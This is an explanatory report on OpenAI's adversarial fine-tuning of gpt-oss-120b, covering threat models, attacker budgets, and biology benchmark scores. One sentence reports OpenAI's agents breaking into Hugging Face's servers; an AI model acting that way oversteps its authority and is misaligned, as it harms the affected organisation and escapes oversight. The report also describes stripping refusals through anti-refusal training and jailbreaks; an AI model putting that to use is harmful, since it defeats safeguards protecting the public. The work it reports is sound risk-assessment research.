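# Release risk claims for open-weight AI models that rest on adversarial fine-tuning

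## What a risk claim about an open-weight model can rest on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that publishes one usually also publishes a statement about its risks. That statement has to cover versions that do not exist yet, because people who download the model can retrain it. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its risk statement rested partly on copies of the larger model that its researchers had trained to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. This is adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

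### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a very long calculation that combines the text it receives with billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. Everything the model has learned is stored in those numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

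Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that computation for free.

Fine-tuning means training a model further from its existing weights, usually on far less data than the original training used. The model can learn by imitating example answers. It can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which it produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

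Models learn to refuse requests in the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for refusing requests that break its policies, such as requests for illicit advice, so the model strongly tends to refuse them. This tendency is stored in the same file as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and anyone with the file can run the same kind of training but reward the model for complying instead.

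### What a release gives up

Most people use large AI models through the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights, sees the requests and can act on them. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, such a provider can filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access. These measures all require traffic to pass through the provider's servers, which doesn't happen when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

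In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would have had no accounts to close. NTIA's *Public Safety* similarly finds that methods for limiting abuse when customers fine-tune a model on its developer's servers do not reliably work once the weights are widely available.

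Release also ends the developer's ability to fix every copy of the model. If a hosted model turns out to give away something dangerous, its developer can change it for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies people saved will still work. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. Thinking Machines Lab, another open-weight developer, likewise writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that "release is irreversible."

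A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add some protection through its own filters and monitoring. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on how to do so. These measures protect the company's customers but do not stop an attacker, who has no reason to install them.

None of this settles whether to publish weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights widen access to advanced AI and strengthen defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports an example that supports them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on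 advanced closed models had mistaken its forensic work for an attack. But because publishing weights is irreversible, the assessment before release is the last one that can prevent it, whereas the provider of a hosted service can learn from the first month of misuse.

### Willingness and ability

A model's willingness to do a task is easily confused with its ability to do it. Willingness here means the measured rate at which the model complies with requests, which depends heavily on its refusal training. Ability depends on the knowledge and skill in its weights. What an ordinary user gets from the model depends on both. An attacker who has the weights can change the model's willingness fairly easily, so its ability matters more for the worst case.

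Wallace, Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score would be badly wrong as a measure of its knowledge.

Developers have three kinds of evidence to draw on, and they differ in how much of the attacker's work the tester has already done.

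A risk claim can rest on **refusal rates of the shipped model**. In an as-shipped evaluation, the tester sends harmful requests to the model exactly as it will be released and counts how often it stays within policy. OpenAI reported many such figures for gpt-oss-120b, each giving the share of answers that a grading model judged not to be unsafe. On the harder of its two sets of conversations, the score was 0.817 for illicit requests involving violence and 0.692 for illicit requests without it. When testers wrapped requests in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, the scores ran from 0.979 to 0.993. These figures are useful to a business that will deploy the model unchanged, and they give some idea of what a casual misuser would get. They don't show how a copy would behave after someone changed its weights, and this is true of jailbreak tests too, because they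 change only the prompt. Wallace and colleagues call this the "one key flaw" in the refusal rates that earlier open-weight releases had reported.

**Capability of a helpful-only version.** Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests it was taught to refuse, and the result is called a helpful-only version. OpenAI made one by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and Wallace and colleagues report that the procedure can preserve scores on general benchmarks. Testing this version measures the capabilities already in the released weights, but not any that an attacker could add. The test is also realistic, because similar versions will circulate after release. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for models stripped of their refusals.

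**Capability after fine-tuning aimed at a dangerous domain.** The tester then trains the model on material from the field, and to use tools such as a web browser, to make it as skilled in that field as possible. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one bears on an attacker who wants to improve the model as well as unlock it. Its weakness is that the result depends on the tester as much as on the model. A low score may mean that the model can't improve much further, or that the tester had too little data or chose a poor method.

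An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. A developer tests two models on 100 openly dangerous questions about laboratory work. It has decided in advance to treat 50 correct answers as an indicative threshold, meaning a sign, though not proof, that a model has reached a worrying level.

| Evidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused, as shipped | 98 | 98 |
| Correct answers, helpful-only version | 34 | 9 |
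| Correct answers after fine-tuning on dangerous biology | 47 | 12 |

A developer that published only the first row would make the same safety claim for both models. The second row shows that Model B mostly could not have answered the questions it refuses, while Model A's refusals hold back real knowledge. The third row shows that a determined tester could raise Model A's score by another 13 points to 47, just under the threshold of 50. A score of 55 would have shown that fine-tuning can carry the model past the threshold, even if other attempts had scored lower. A score of 47 is weaker evidence that it cannot, because a team with better data might gain the missing three points.

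OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and for fine-tuning as well if the weights will be released. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's full capability, including training, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI had already argued that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

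Most of the biology tests that OpenAI used ask about harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills as harmful work, which complicates all three rows. The shipped model mostly answers these harmless questions, so removing its refusals changes little. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their four main biology tests. The first and second kinds of evidence differ most when the questions are openly malicious.

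### What OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

The framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in a category when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues write that a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. Counterfactual uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it, so a model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives little. The framework describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its baseline for comparison is unlimited access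 to the tools available in 2021. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, rather than a known one, belongs to the next level up, Critical. High describes how much help a model can give and does not forecast an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* noted that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so a later claim of "below High" may mean something different.

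OpenAI first ran its standard tests on gpt-oss-120b as shipped and found it below the indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories. The model card then addresses two further questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in the biological and chemical domain or in cybersecurity. OpenAI simulated an attacker with ample skill and money and trained one version of the model for each domain. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders that reviews such evidence, concluded that neither version reached High, even though the fine-tuning used OpenAI's own training systems. The conclusion was a closer call in biology, where OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High, than in cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues judged existing frontier models to be solidly below High.

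The question leaves out self-improvement. A model reaches High in that category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. OpenAI fine-tuned only for the two domains where it saw a plausible chance of reaching High. Wallace and colleagues say they left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the threshold and a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to raise the broad skills involved by much. OpenAI did test the released model on repairing software, reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes and replicating research papers. Its earlier models o3 and o4-mini scored highest on all three, though gpt-oss trailed o4-mini by only two percentage points on the code changes. The decision not to fine-tune for self-improvement is sensible, since gpt-oss had already had extensive training of this general sort.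 But it rests on a judgement about what fine-tuning would do, which OpenAI did not test by experiment, so the claim for self-improvement is weaker than the claims for the other two domains.

The second question is whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI again answered no, but its model card describes the supporting evidence in two slightly different ways. According to one passage, existing open models come near the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on most evaluations. According to another, some open model already scores at or near "gpt-oss-120b", with no mention of fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues are more guarded, writing that the release may contribute a small amount of new biological risk and that the fine-tuned version was in general the most capable of the open models they compared. Their data support the claim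 that the release brings no significant advance, but not that it brings no advance at all.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A risk claim can concern absolute risk, which is the risk a model poses regardless of what else is available, or marginal risk, which is what its release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, citing the lack of meaningful interventions once weights are released.

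A model with high absolute risk adds little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already on the internet, and a developer could cite this to defend publishing it. The baseline for marginal risk can also rise with each release. Suppose that the best open model scores 45 on the invented test after fine-tuning. Model A is then released at 47, a rival at 49 and a third developer's model at 51. Each developer can truthfully say that it added two points, but together the releases have taken open models past the threshold of 50. Wallace and colleagues warn of this sequence and ask developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

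The definition of High offers some protection against the drift because its baseline stays fixed at the tools of 2021, however many models appear later. A marginal claim, by contrast, holds only for the models the developer compared at the time. In OpenAI's case, that set changed during testing, when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two of the open models behind its second answer, were released.

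## Which attacker the test assumes

OpenAI's conclusion that fine-tuning did not take gpt-oss-120b to High capability applies only to attackers no better equipped than the one its researchers simulated. Wallace and colleagues' threat model, or description of the assumed attacker, is a single paragraph. The attacker has technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and access to strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. They can also collect data on harmful skills in the chosen field and spend "7 figures USD" on processor time. But they lack the expertise and computing power to train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch, so they have to start from weights that someone else has published.

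In the model card, OpenAI gives a shorter version that mentions a large compute budget but leaves out the dollar figure and the limit on training from scratch. Anyone judging the claim needs the longer version, because both details affect who counts as a possible attacker.

### Who fits the description

Reinforcement learning is harder for an attacker than training on example answers, because the model has to keep producing new answers throughout training. For the skills at issue here, the model also has to operate a web browser or a command line while it trains. Probably few teams outside AI companies have software that does this reliably for a model with 117 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal techniques and the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, rather than trying to imitate a home-made setup.

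Simulating such a strong attacker is useful because if OpenAI's own staff cannot bring the model to High capability, people with less skill and worse tools should not be able to either. But this argument only covers attackers who are weaker in every respect. A government laboratory might have worse training software than OpenAI but a large store of unpublished data on pathogens, and OpenAI's result doesn't show how far that laboratory would get.

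Some real organisations have skills of this kind. Wallace and colleagues cite "uncensored" models, including one that the search company Perplexity made by further training DeepSeek's R1 and then published. Nothing suggests that Perplexity meant any harm, but it had the engineers and the infrastructure. A biotechnology company with a good machine-learning team might also have the skills, as might a state weapons programme that recruited such a team. It is less clear whether the state-backed hacking groups that OpenAI described to NTIA have them, because using OpenAI's hosted models doesn't show that they could run a large training job themselves.

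A person working alone with a free program for removing refusals falls well short of the description. So does a violent group with money but no engineers, unless it can hire some. A typical university laboratory has the knowledge but probably not the budget. The developers of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 exceed the description because they have trained comparable models from scratch.

### What a million dollars buys

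"Seven figures" covers everything from $1 million to just under $10 million, which is a wide range for a threat model. The training run for gpt-oss-120b gives a way to judge it. Its 2.1 million processor-hours were H100-hours, meaning hours on one of NVIDIA's H100 processors. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a survey of the rental market, an H100 cost about $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025, two months after the release. At that price:

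- $1,000,000 ÷ $1.70 = about 588,000 H100-hours
- 588,000 ÷ 2,100,000 = 28% of the training run
- 2,100,000 × $1.70 = about $3.6 million for the whole run

Other prices give similar results. SemiAnalysis put the same contract at $2.35 an hour by March 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, assumed between $1.50 and $3 when it estimated what OpenAI spent training GPT-4.5, and gave $2 as the general industry trend.

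| Price per H100-hour | Share of the run that $1 million buys | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (low estimate) | 32% | $3.2 million |
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | 28% | $3.6 million |
| $2.00 (industry trend) | 24% | $4.2 million |
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | 20% | $4.9 million |
| $3.00 (high estimate) | 16% | $6.3 million |

The whole run costs a seven-figure sum at every price in the table. An attacker at the bottom of OpenAI's range could pay for roughly a quarter of it, while one near the top could pay for all of it, and for more than twice that at the October 2025 price. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took just over a tenth as many hours, so even $1 million would more than cover its run.

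The dollar figure doesn't account for time. At $1.70 an hour each, $1 million rents about 67 H100s for a year, and repeating the gpt-oss-120b run on them would take more than three and a half years. An attacker also may not be able to find enough processors to rent. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that even 64 H100s, or the closely related H200s, were hard to get, and half the providers it asked had sold out.

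A developer writing its own threat model would do well to state the attacker's budget in processor-hours as well as dollars. A million dollars bought about 588,000 H100-hours at the October 2025 price but about 426,000 at the price five months later, so a threat model stated only in dollars described a weaker attacker by then.

### Whether compute or expertise rules out training from scratch

Wallace and colleagues say that their attacker lacks both the expertise and the compute to build a comparable model. A budget of $1 million is too small to pay for the compute, but $5 million may be enough if the training run is the only cost counted. For an attacker with the larger budget, the assumption therefore has to rest on lack of expertise.

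Building such a model costs more than a single run. The 2.1 million hours appear in the model card's section on pre-training, so they may not include later training. Developers also use compute for experiments and discarded runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which covers OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, found that final runs made up less than half of the compute budget for research and development. If the same held for gpt-oss-120b, the total would be more than $7 million at $1.70 an hour and more than $8.4 million at $2. These figures are rough because Epoch AI compared whole companies, whose research covers many products, and because an imitator could skip experiments whose results are already public. Even so, the total would be near the top of the seven-figure range and not clearly above it.

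For a well-funded attacker, the main obstacle is expertise. To repeat the project, the attacker would have to collect and filter trillions of words and word fragments of training text, keep a large cluster running for months, and then train the resulting model to reason. OpenAI used techniques similar to those behind its o3 model for that last stage, but the model card describes them only in outline.

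The simulated attacker can use one of the best reinforcement-learning systems in the world but cannot pre-train a model. This combination is slightly odd, because real teams with the first skill would often have the second or could hire people who do. The limit makes more sense as a way to focus the test on the people for whom the release matters most. A group that could build its own gpt-oss-120b doesn't depend on OpenAI publishing one, although the download would still save it several million dollars and considerable effort.

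The assumed attacker, who can pay for a quarter of the original training run, could also pay for substantial extra pre-training, for instance on the biology texts that OpenAI filtered out. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and did not try this. They have indirect evidence that extra biology text would bring no quick gains, but they also list its omission as one reason their test may not have reached the model's full capability.

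### An expert modifies the model and a novice uses it

The threat model and the biology threshold seem at first to concern different people. The simulated attacker is an expert with a large budget, while the threshold is about help to novices, who could not do the fine-tuning themselves. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

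The two descriptions are compatible because one person can modify a model and another can use it. Running a fine-tuned model doesn't take the skill needed to make it, so one capable group can do the fine-tuning and publish the weights for anyone to download. It therefore makes sense to have experts fine-tune the model and then ask how much the finished model would help a beginner. Wallace and colleagues say that the expert data helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices. That bound holds as long as nobody better equipped than OpenAI's testers publishes a modified version.

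Running the model takes far less equipment than training it. The larger gpt-oss model needs a single processor, which a person can rent by the hour, and OpenAI designed the smaller one to run on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. The novice would also need some of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. OpenAI trained its biology version to use a web browser, and the model would probably be less helpful without one. A group that published the weights could publish the scaffold with them.

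Modified models already circulate widely. In a May 2026 Financial Times investigation, carried in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the maker of one program for removing refusals said people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and they don't show that anyone has published a model trained to be better at dangerous biology, which takes much more work than removing refusals.

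Novices could get a more dangerous model from developers with no bad intentions, even though a group that had spent a million dollars on a model for making weapons might well keep it secret. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous capability could also be a by-product of fine-tuning for harmless purposes such as general science. A company could publish a model that is better at laboratory work, and a hobbyist could remove its refusals the same week. The hobbyist may not be necessary, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

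In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to carry out more operations than their staff could manage. The group that fine-tunes the model may then also be the one that uses it, and it matters less whether the model ever reaches a novice. Such attackers can also supply skills the model lacks, so a model that could not finish an attack alone might still be useful to them.

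### Four kinds of actor

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.ai give a fuller list of the people who might misuse an open-weight model, divided into four tiers. The right-hand column below compares each tier with OpenAI's simulated attacker.

| Tier | What they can do | Compared with OpenAI's attacker |
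|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways round safeguards; do not change weights | Far weaker; closest to the novice in the biology threshold |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune and edit models with public tools on a single machine | Weaker; could remove refusals |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model, build agents and optimise the complete system | Similar in engineering, perhaps with less money and data |
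| Well-resourced actors | Draw on technical expertise, proprietary data, and money and compute comparable to a developer's | Similar or stronger; some could train from scratch |

The attacker OpenAI assumes falls between the top two tiers. It has a leading developer's training software but a much smaller budget, and it cannot build its own model.

Tse and colleagues argue that how the tiers interact matters more than what any one of them can do. A professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered version for ordinary users to run. A developer that assessed each tier separately would miss this. It might find that ordinary users lack the skill to make the model dangerous and that the organisations with the skill have little interest in doing so, and conclude that the risk was low.

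Because an open-weight release reaches every tier at once, Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to start worrying at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. OpenAI's choice of attacker comes close to this, except for the limit on training from scratch.

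In the same framework, however, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models, because these models take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. This argument is persuasive for a model that needs a rack of servers, but less so for gpt-oss-120b, which was built to fit on one processor. It also applies more strongly to making a modified version than to using one, since a third party can host even a very large model for people who could not run it themselves.

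### What METR asked about the attacker

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. One of its six high-urgency recommendations was that OpenAI clarify what it assumed about the compute, machine-learning expertise and data available to low-resource actors. OpenAI added to the paper in response, and METR counts the recommendation as implemented, citing the paragraph on the threat model. OpenAI says in the model card that it had also flagged future cost estimates for follow-up.

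The answer is only partly satisfying because the published paragraph describes one attacker, whose seven-figure budget is low only by comparison with a company like OpenAI. It leaves out what someone with a few thousand dollars could do. But Wallace and colleagues do distinguish attackers who only disable refusals from sophisticated ones who also train the model in a dangerous field, and they report results for a version with anti-refusal training alone. Those results are the better guide to a low-resource attacker. They may still overstate what such an attacker could achieve, since OpenAI removed the refusals with its own training software and tried to preserve the model's abilities, which a cruder attempt could damage.

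The threat model also leaves out actors with more resources than the simulated attacker. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider whether such an actor could increase the model's dangerous capabilities, by accident or on purpose. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on.

This exclusion is significant because the example is so ordinary. The start-up could do its part without breaking any rules, because OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify a model and pass it on. It would have a commercial reason to make the model better at biology and, if the business went well, a larger budget and better data than OpenAI's attacker. It might not publish the weights, since companies usually want to keep what they have paid for. But if it did, novices could download a more capable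 model than the one OpenAI tested, and OpenAI's finding would not cover it.

### Where the assumed attacker is stronger or weaker than a real one

OpenAI's simulation gives the attacker advantages in some respects but not in others. The table compares what its testers had with what a capable attacker outside the company might have.

| | OpenAI's testers | A capable outside attacker | The simulated attacker is |
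|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models | Public tools, or software built for the purpose | Stronger |
| Knowledge of the model | Advice on training settings from colleagues at OpenAI | Published documents, and trial and error | Stronger |
| Expert data | Internal biology data, some of it made with outside specialists, and public data | Public data and whatever its own experts can write | Usually stronger |
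| Real attack material | No examples of real, previously unknown software flaws | Possibly some of its own | Weaker in cybersecurity |
| Time | A release schedule | Years, if it wants them | Weaker |
| Later techniques | Methods available in mid-2025 | Anything developed since | Weaker |
| Other models | Some help from OpenAI models in making training data; tests of gpt-oss on its own | Several models working together, including newer ones | Weaker |

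The schedule was tight enough to affect the test. METR reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An attacker has no such deadline and can return to the project when better tools appear. Wallace and colleagues say that more elaborate scaffolds and combinations with other models, among other things, might have raised their scores.

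The advantages and disadvantages don't cancel out, partly because they change at different rates. OpenAI's lead in training software was probably largest on the day of release, and public tools have had time to catch up since. Meanwhile, attackers keep gaining time and more techniques to choose from. The test is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could have done with gpt-oss in the months after August 2025 than of what one could do with the same weights several years later.

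An attacker who combines gpt-oss with a newer, much stronger open model may end up with a system far more capable than anything OpenAI tested. But if the stronger model supplies most of that capability, the attacker could have done nearly as well without gpt-oss. In that case, the absolute risk would have risen, but the marginal risk from OpenAI's release might have fallen.

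## Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case in biology

An attacker who wants help with biological weapons from gpt-oss has to stop the model refusing and then make up for gaps in its knowledge. Wallace and colleagues simulated both steps with reinforcement learning, starting from a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b. They kept the resulting weights private and only outlined the training, to avoid giving attackers a method. Readers can still identify the components of the training from the outline and estimate roughly what each one added from the published scores.

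### Removing the refusals

The anti-refusal stage cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%. Earlier researchers had removed safeguards from other open-weight models by training them to imitate example answers, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes in the model card that its training system adds capabilities while preserving the model's reasoning, and that it had already used the procedure to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

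If this stage damaged the model, the model would score badly regardless of how much dangerous knowledge it had. Wallace and colleagues could hold scores steady on general benchmarks by lightly adjusting the training settings. These benchmarks include GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. GPQA is a reasonable check on general scientific reasoning, but it would not catch a small loss in a narrower skill, and there is a hint of such a loss in the biology scores.

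### Browsing and expert data

To make the model better at biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it to search the web while working on a problem, alternating between reasoning and reading pages. The model could already use a browser, but they trained it further because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. A plausible reason, which OpenAI notes in the model card, is that smaller models have less factual knowledge than larger ones and make up more facts, and looking things up tends to help.

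The training material came from several places:

- public question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory methods
- internal question sets, including one on practical know-how that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work
- a new set of exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment
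- browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research product
- the anti-refusal data

Wallace and colleagues built the protocol exercises because, in their first experiments, the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging protocols. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

Protocol debugging mattered most for the risk claim. METR (2025) explains that o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging, so a model's score on it seemed especially likely to decide whether OpenAI would treat the model as High. METR made several recommendations about this test. After the outside review, OpenAI added more debugging data to the training and wrote a second debugging test.

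The training mixture included anti-refusal data, so the model lost its refusals and gained skills in the same run. Comparing only the scores from before and after the run would therefore combine the effects of both changes. To separate them, Wallace and colleagues also reported scores for a version with anti-refusal training alone and for one with anti-refusal training and browsing.

### Four tests and their human baselines

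OpenAI ran four main biology tests of its own. Each has a human baseline, a score experts achieved on the same kind of questions, but OpenAI calculated the baselines in different ways.

| Test | Format | What it measures | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon long-form questions | Long written answers | Sensitive information about making a biological threat | About 20% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Know-how that people rarely write down | 80% (consensus); 63% (80th percentile) |
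| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions | Finding mistakes in published protocols | 54%; 42% (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short-answer questions | Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

**Gryphon long-form questions.** OpenAI wrote these questions with Gryphon Scientific. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. Of the four tests, only this one has questions that are openly about causing harm. Wallace and colleagues call the 20% baseline approximate. The rubrics reward complete answers, which probably favours a model that can write at length without tiring, so a score three times the baseline would not mean three times the expertise.

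**Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.** Some of these questions can be answered only by someone who knows people in the field or tracks down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Others require having tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so models can't have memorised them. OpenAI got the consensus baseline of 80% by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question as one set of answers. The 63% baseline is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores, which four-fifths of them did not exceed. Pooled answers usually score higher than individual ones because people tend to make different mistakes.

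The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original ProtocolQA questions as multiple choice. OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't find the answer by eliminating options. Each question contains a common published protocol with a serious mistake added, along with a description of the disappointing result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test to set the baseline.

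ProtocolQA's protocols are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps. The scientists then invented mistakes, some of them subtle, such as a poor way of breaking up tissue, and described how the experiment would fail. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after a review.

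Twelve other experts set the baseline for TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. That is roughly the third-best score of the twelve. Each of the 52 questions is worth almost two points, so a different twelve experts could easily have produced a threshold several points higher or lower.

A model with web access can search for the answers to tests like these. OpenAI blocked the sites most likely to hold answers, including a large public library of protocols. On ProtocolQA and an older virology test, it also used a classifier to flag suspicious browsing sessions, which its staff then read. These safeguards keep the tests valid as a measure of troubleshooting skill, but the results may slightly understate what the model could do for a real attacker, who can read the blocked sites.

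### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues give these scores, in per cent, for the four versions of the model:

| Version | Gryphon long-form | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with refusals | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Helpful-only | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Helpful-only with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
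| Helpful-only with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Human baseline | about 20 | 80 or 63 | 54 or 42 | 36.4 |

On tacit knowledge, the model gained 7.7 points overall. The biology data added 0.3 points, while browsing alone added more than the total gain. This fits the test, since its questions call for tracking down information, and a model that can search the web can do some of that. Fine-tuning didn't move the model past either human baseline, because the original version already scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts and the final version still scored 4.3 points below the experts' consensus.

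The results on protocol debugging are weaker, although OpenAI had targeted this skill with its new data. The final version scored 1.7 points higher than the original on ProtocolQA, a gain of about two questions out of 108. It answered about 30 correctly, compared with about 45 for the median expert. On TroubleshootingBench it gained 2.7 points, or between one and two questions, and remained about six questions short of the threshold.

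Gains this small could be due to chance. If the 108 ProtocolQA questions were a random sample of all such questions, a score near 28% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. For 52 questions and a score near 26%, the margin would be about 12 points. Comparing two versions on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but probably not enough to make a gain of two questions meaningful. Wallace and colleagues write that the model improved substantially on many biology benchmarks. On these four tests, their data show substantial improvement on tacit knowledge and the Gryphon questions, but not on protocol debugging.

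The anti-refusal stage may also have damaged the model's performance on ProtocolQA. The helpful-only version scored 4.0 points below the original, and browsing and biology training then more than made up the loss. The drop is about four questions and may be due to chance. If it is real, the anti-refusal stage made the model somewhat worse at debugging, and a tester who could avoid that damage might reach a final score a few points above 28.2, which would still be well below the median expert.

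The low ProtocolQA scores at least can't be explained by hidden refusals. One outside recommendation was to check for these, and OpenAI confirmed that the model never refused a question on the test, though its answers were usually wrong.

### How the Gryphon score rose from 0 to 71.5

The largest change in the table is on the Gryphon questions, where the score went from 0.0 to 71.5. Wallace and colleagues plot this rise over the course of the training run, and the curve passes the expert baseline on the way up. Anyone who saw only the curve might conclude that OpenAI had taught an ignorant model a great deal of dangerous biology. The scores for the versions in between give a different picture:

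- 0.0 to 62.5: anti-refusal training alone, which accounts for 87% of the rise
- 62.5 to 66.9: browsing, 6%
- 66.9 to 71.5: biology training, 6%

The 62.5 points come from knowledge already in the original model's weights. That model would have scored about three times the expert baseline if it had not refused to answer. Only the remaining 9 points are new capability, and about half of those come from information the model learned to find and use on the web.

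The breakdown also shows what different attackers could achieve. A hobbyist who strips the refusals with a free program could expect a score of up to about 62.5, depending on how much the program damages the model. To add browsing, an attacker would need a suitable scaffold, and further training to match OpenAI's result. The last 4.6 points required data, some of which OpenAI made with biosecurity specialists. For this kind of question, then, most of the risk comes from the cheapest modification, and the million-dollar attacker gets only a little more than the hobbyist.

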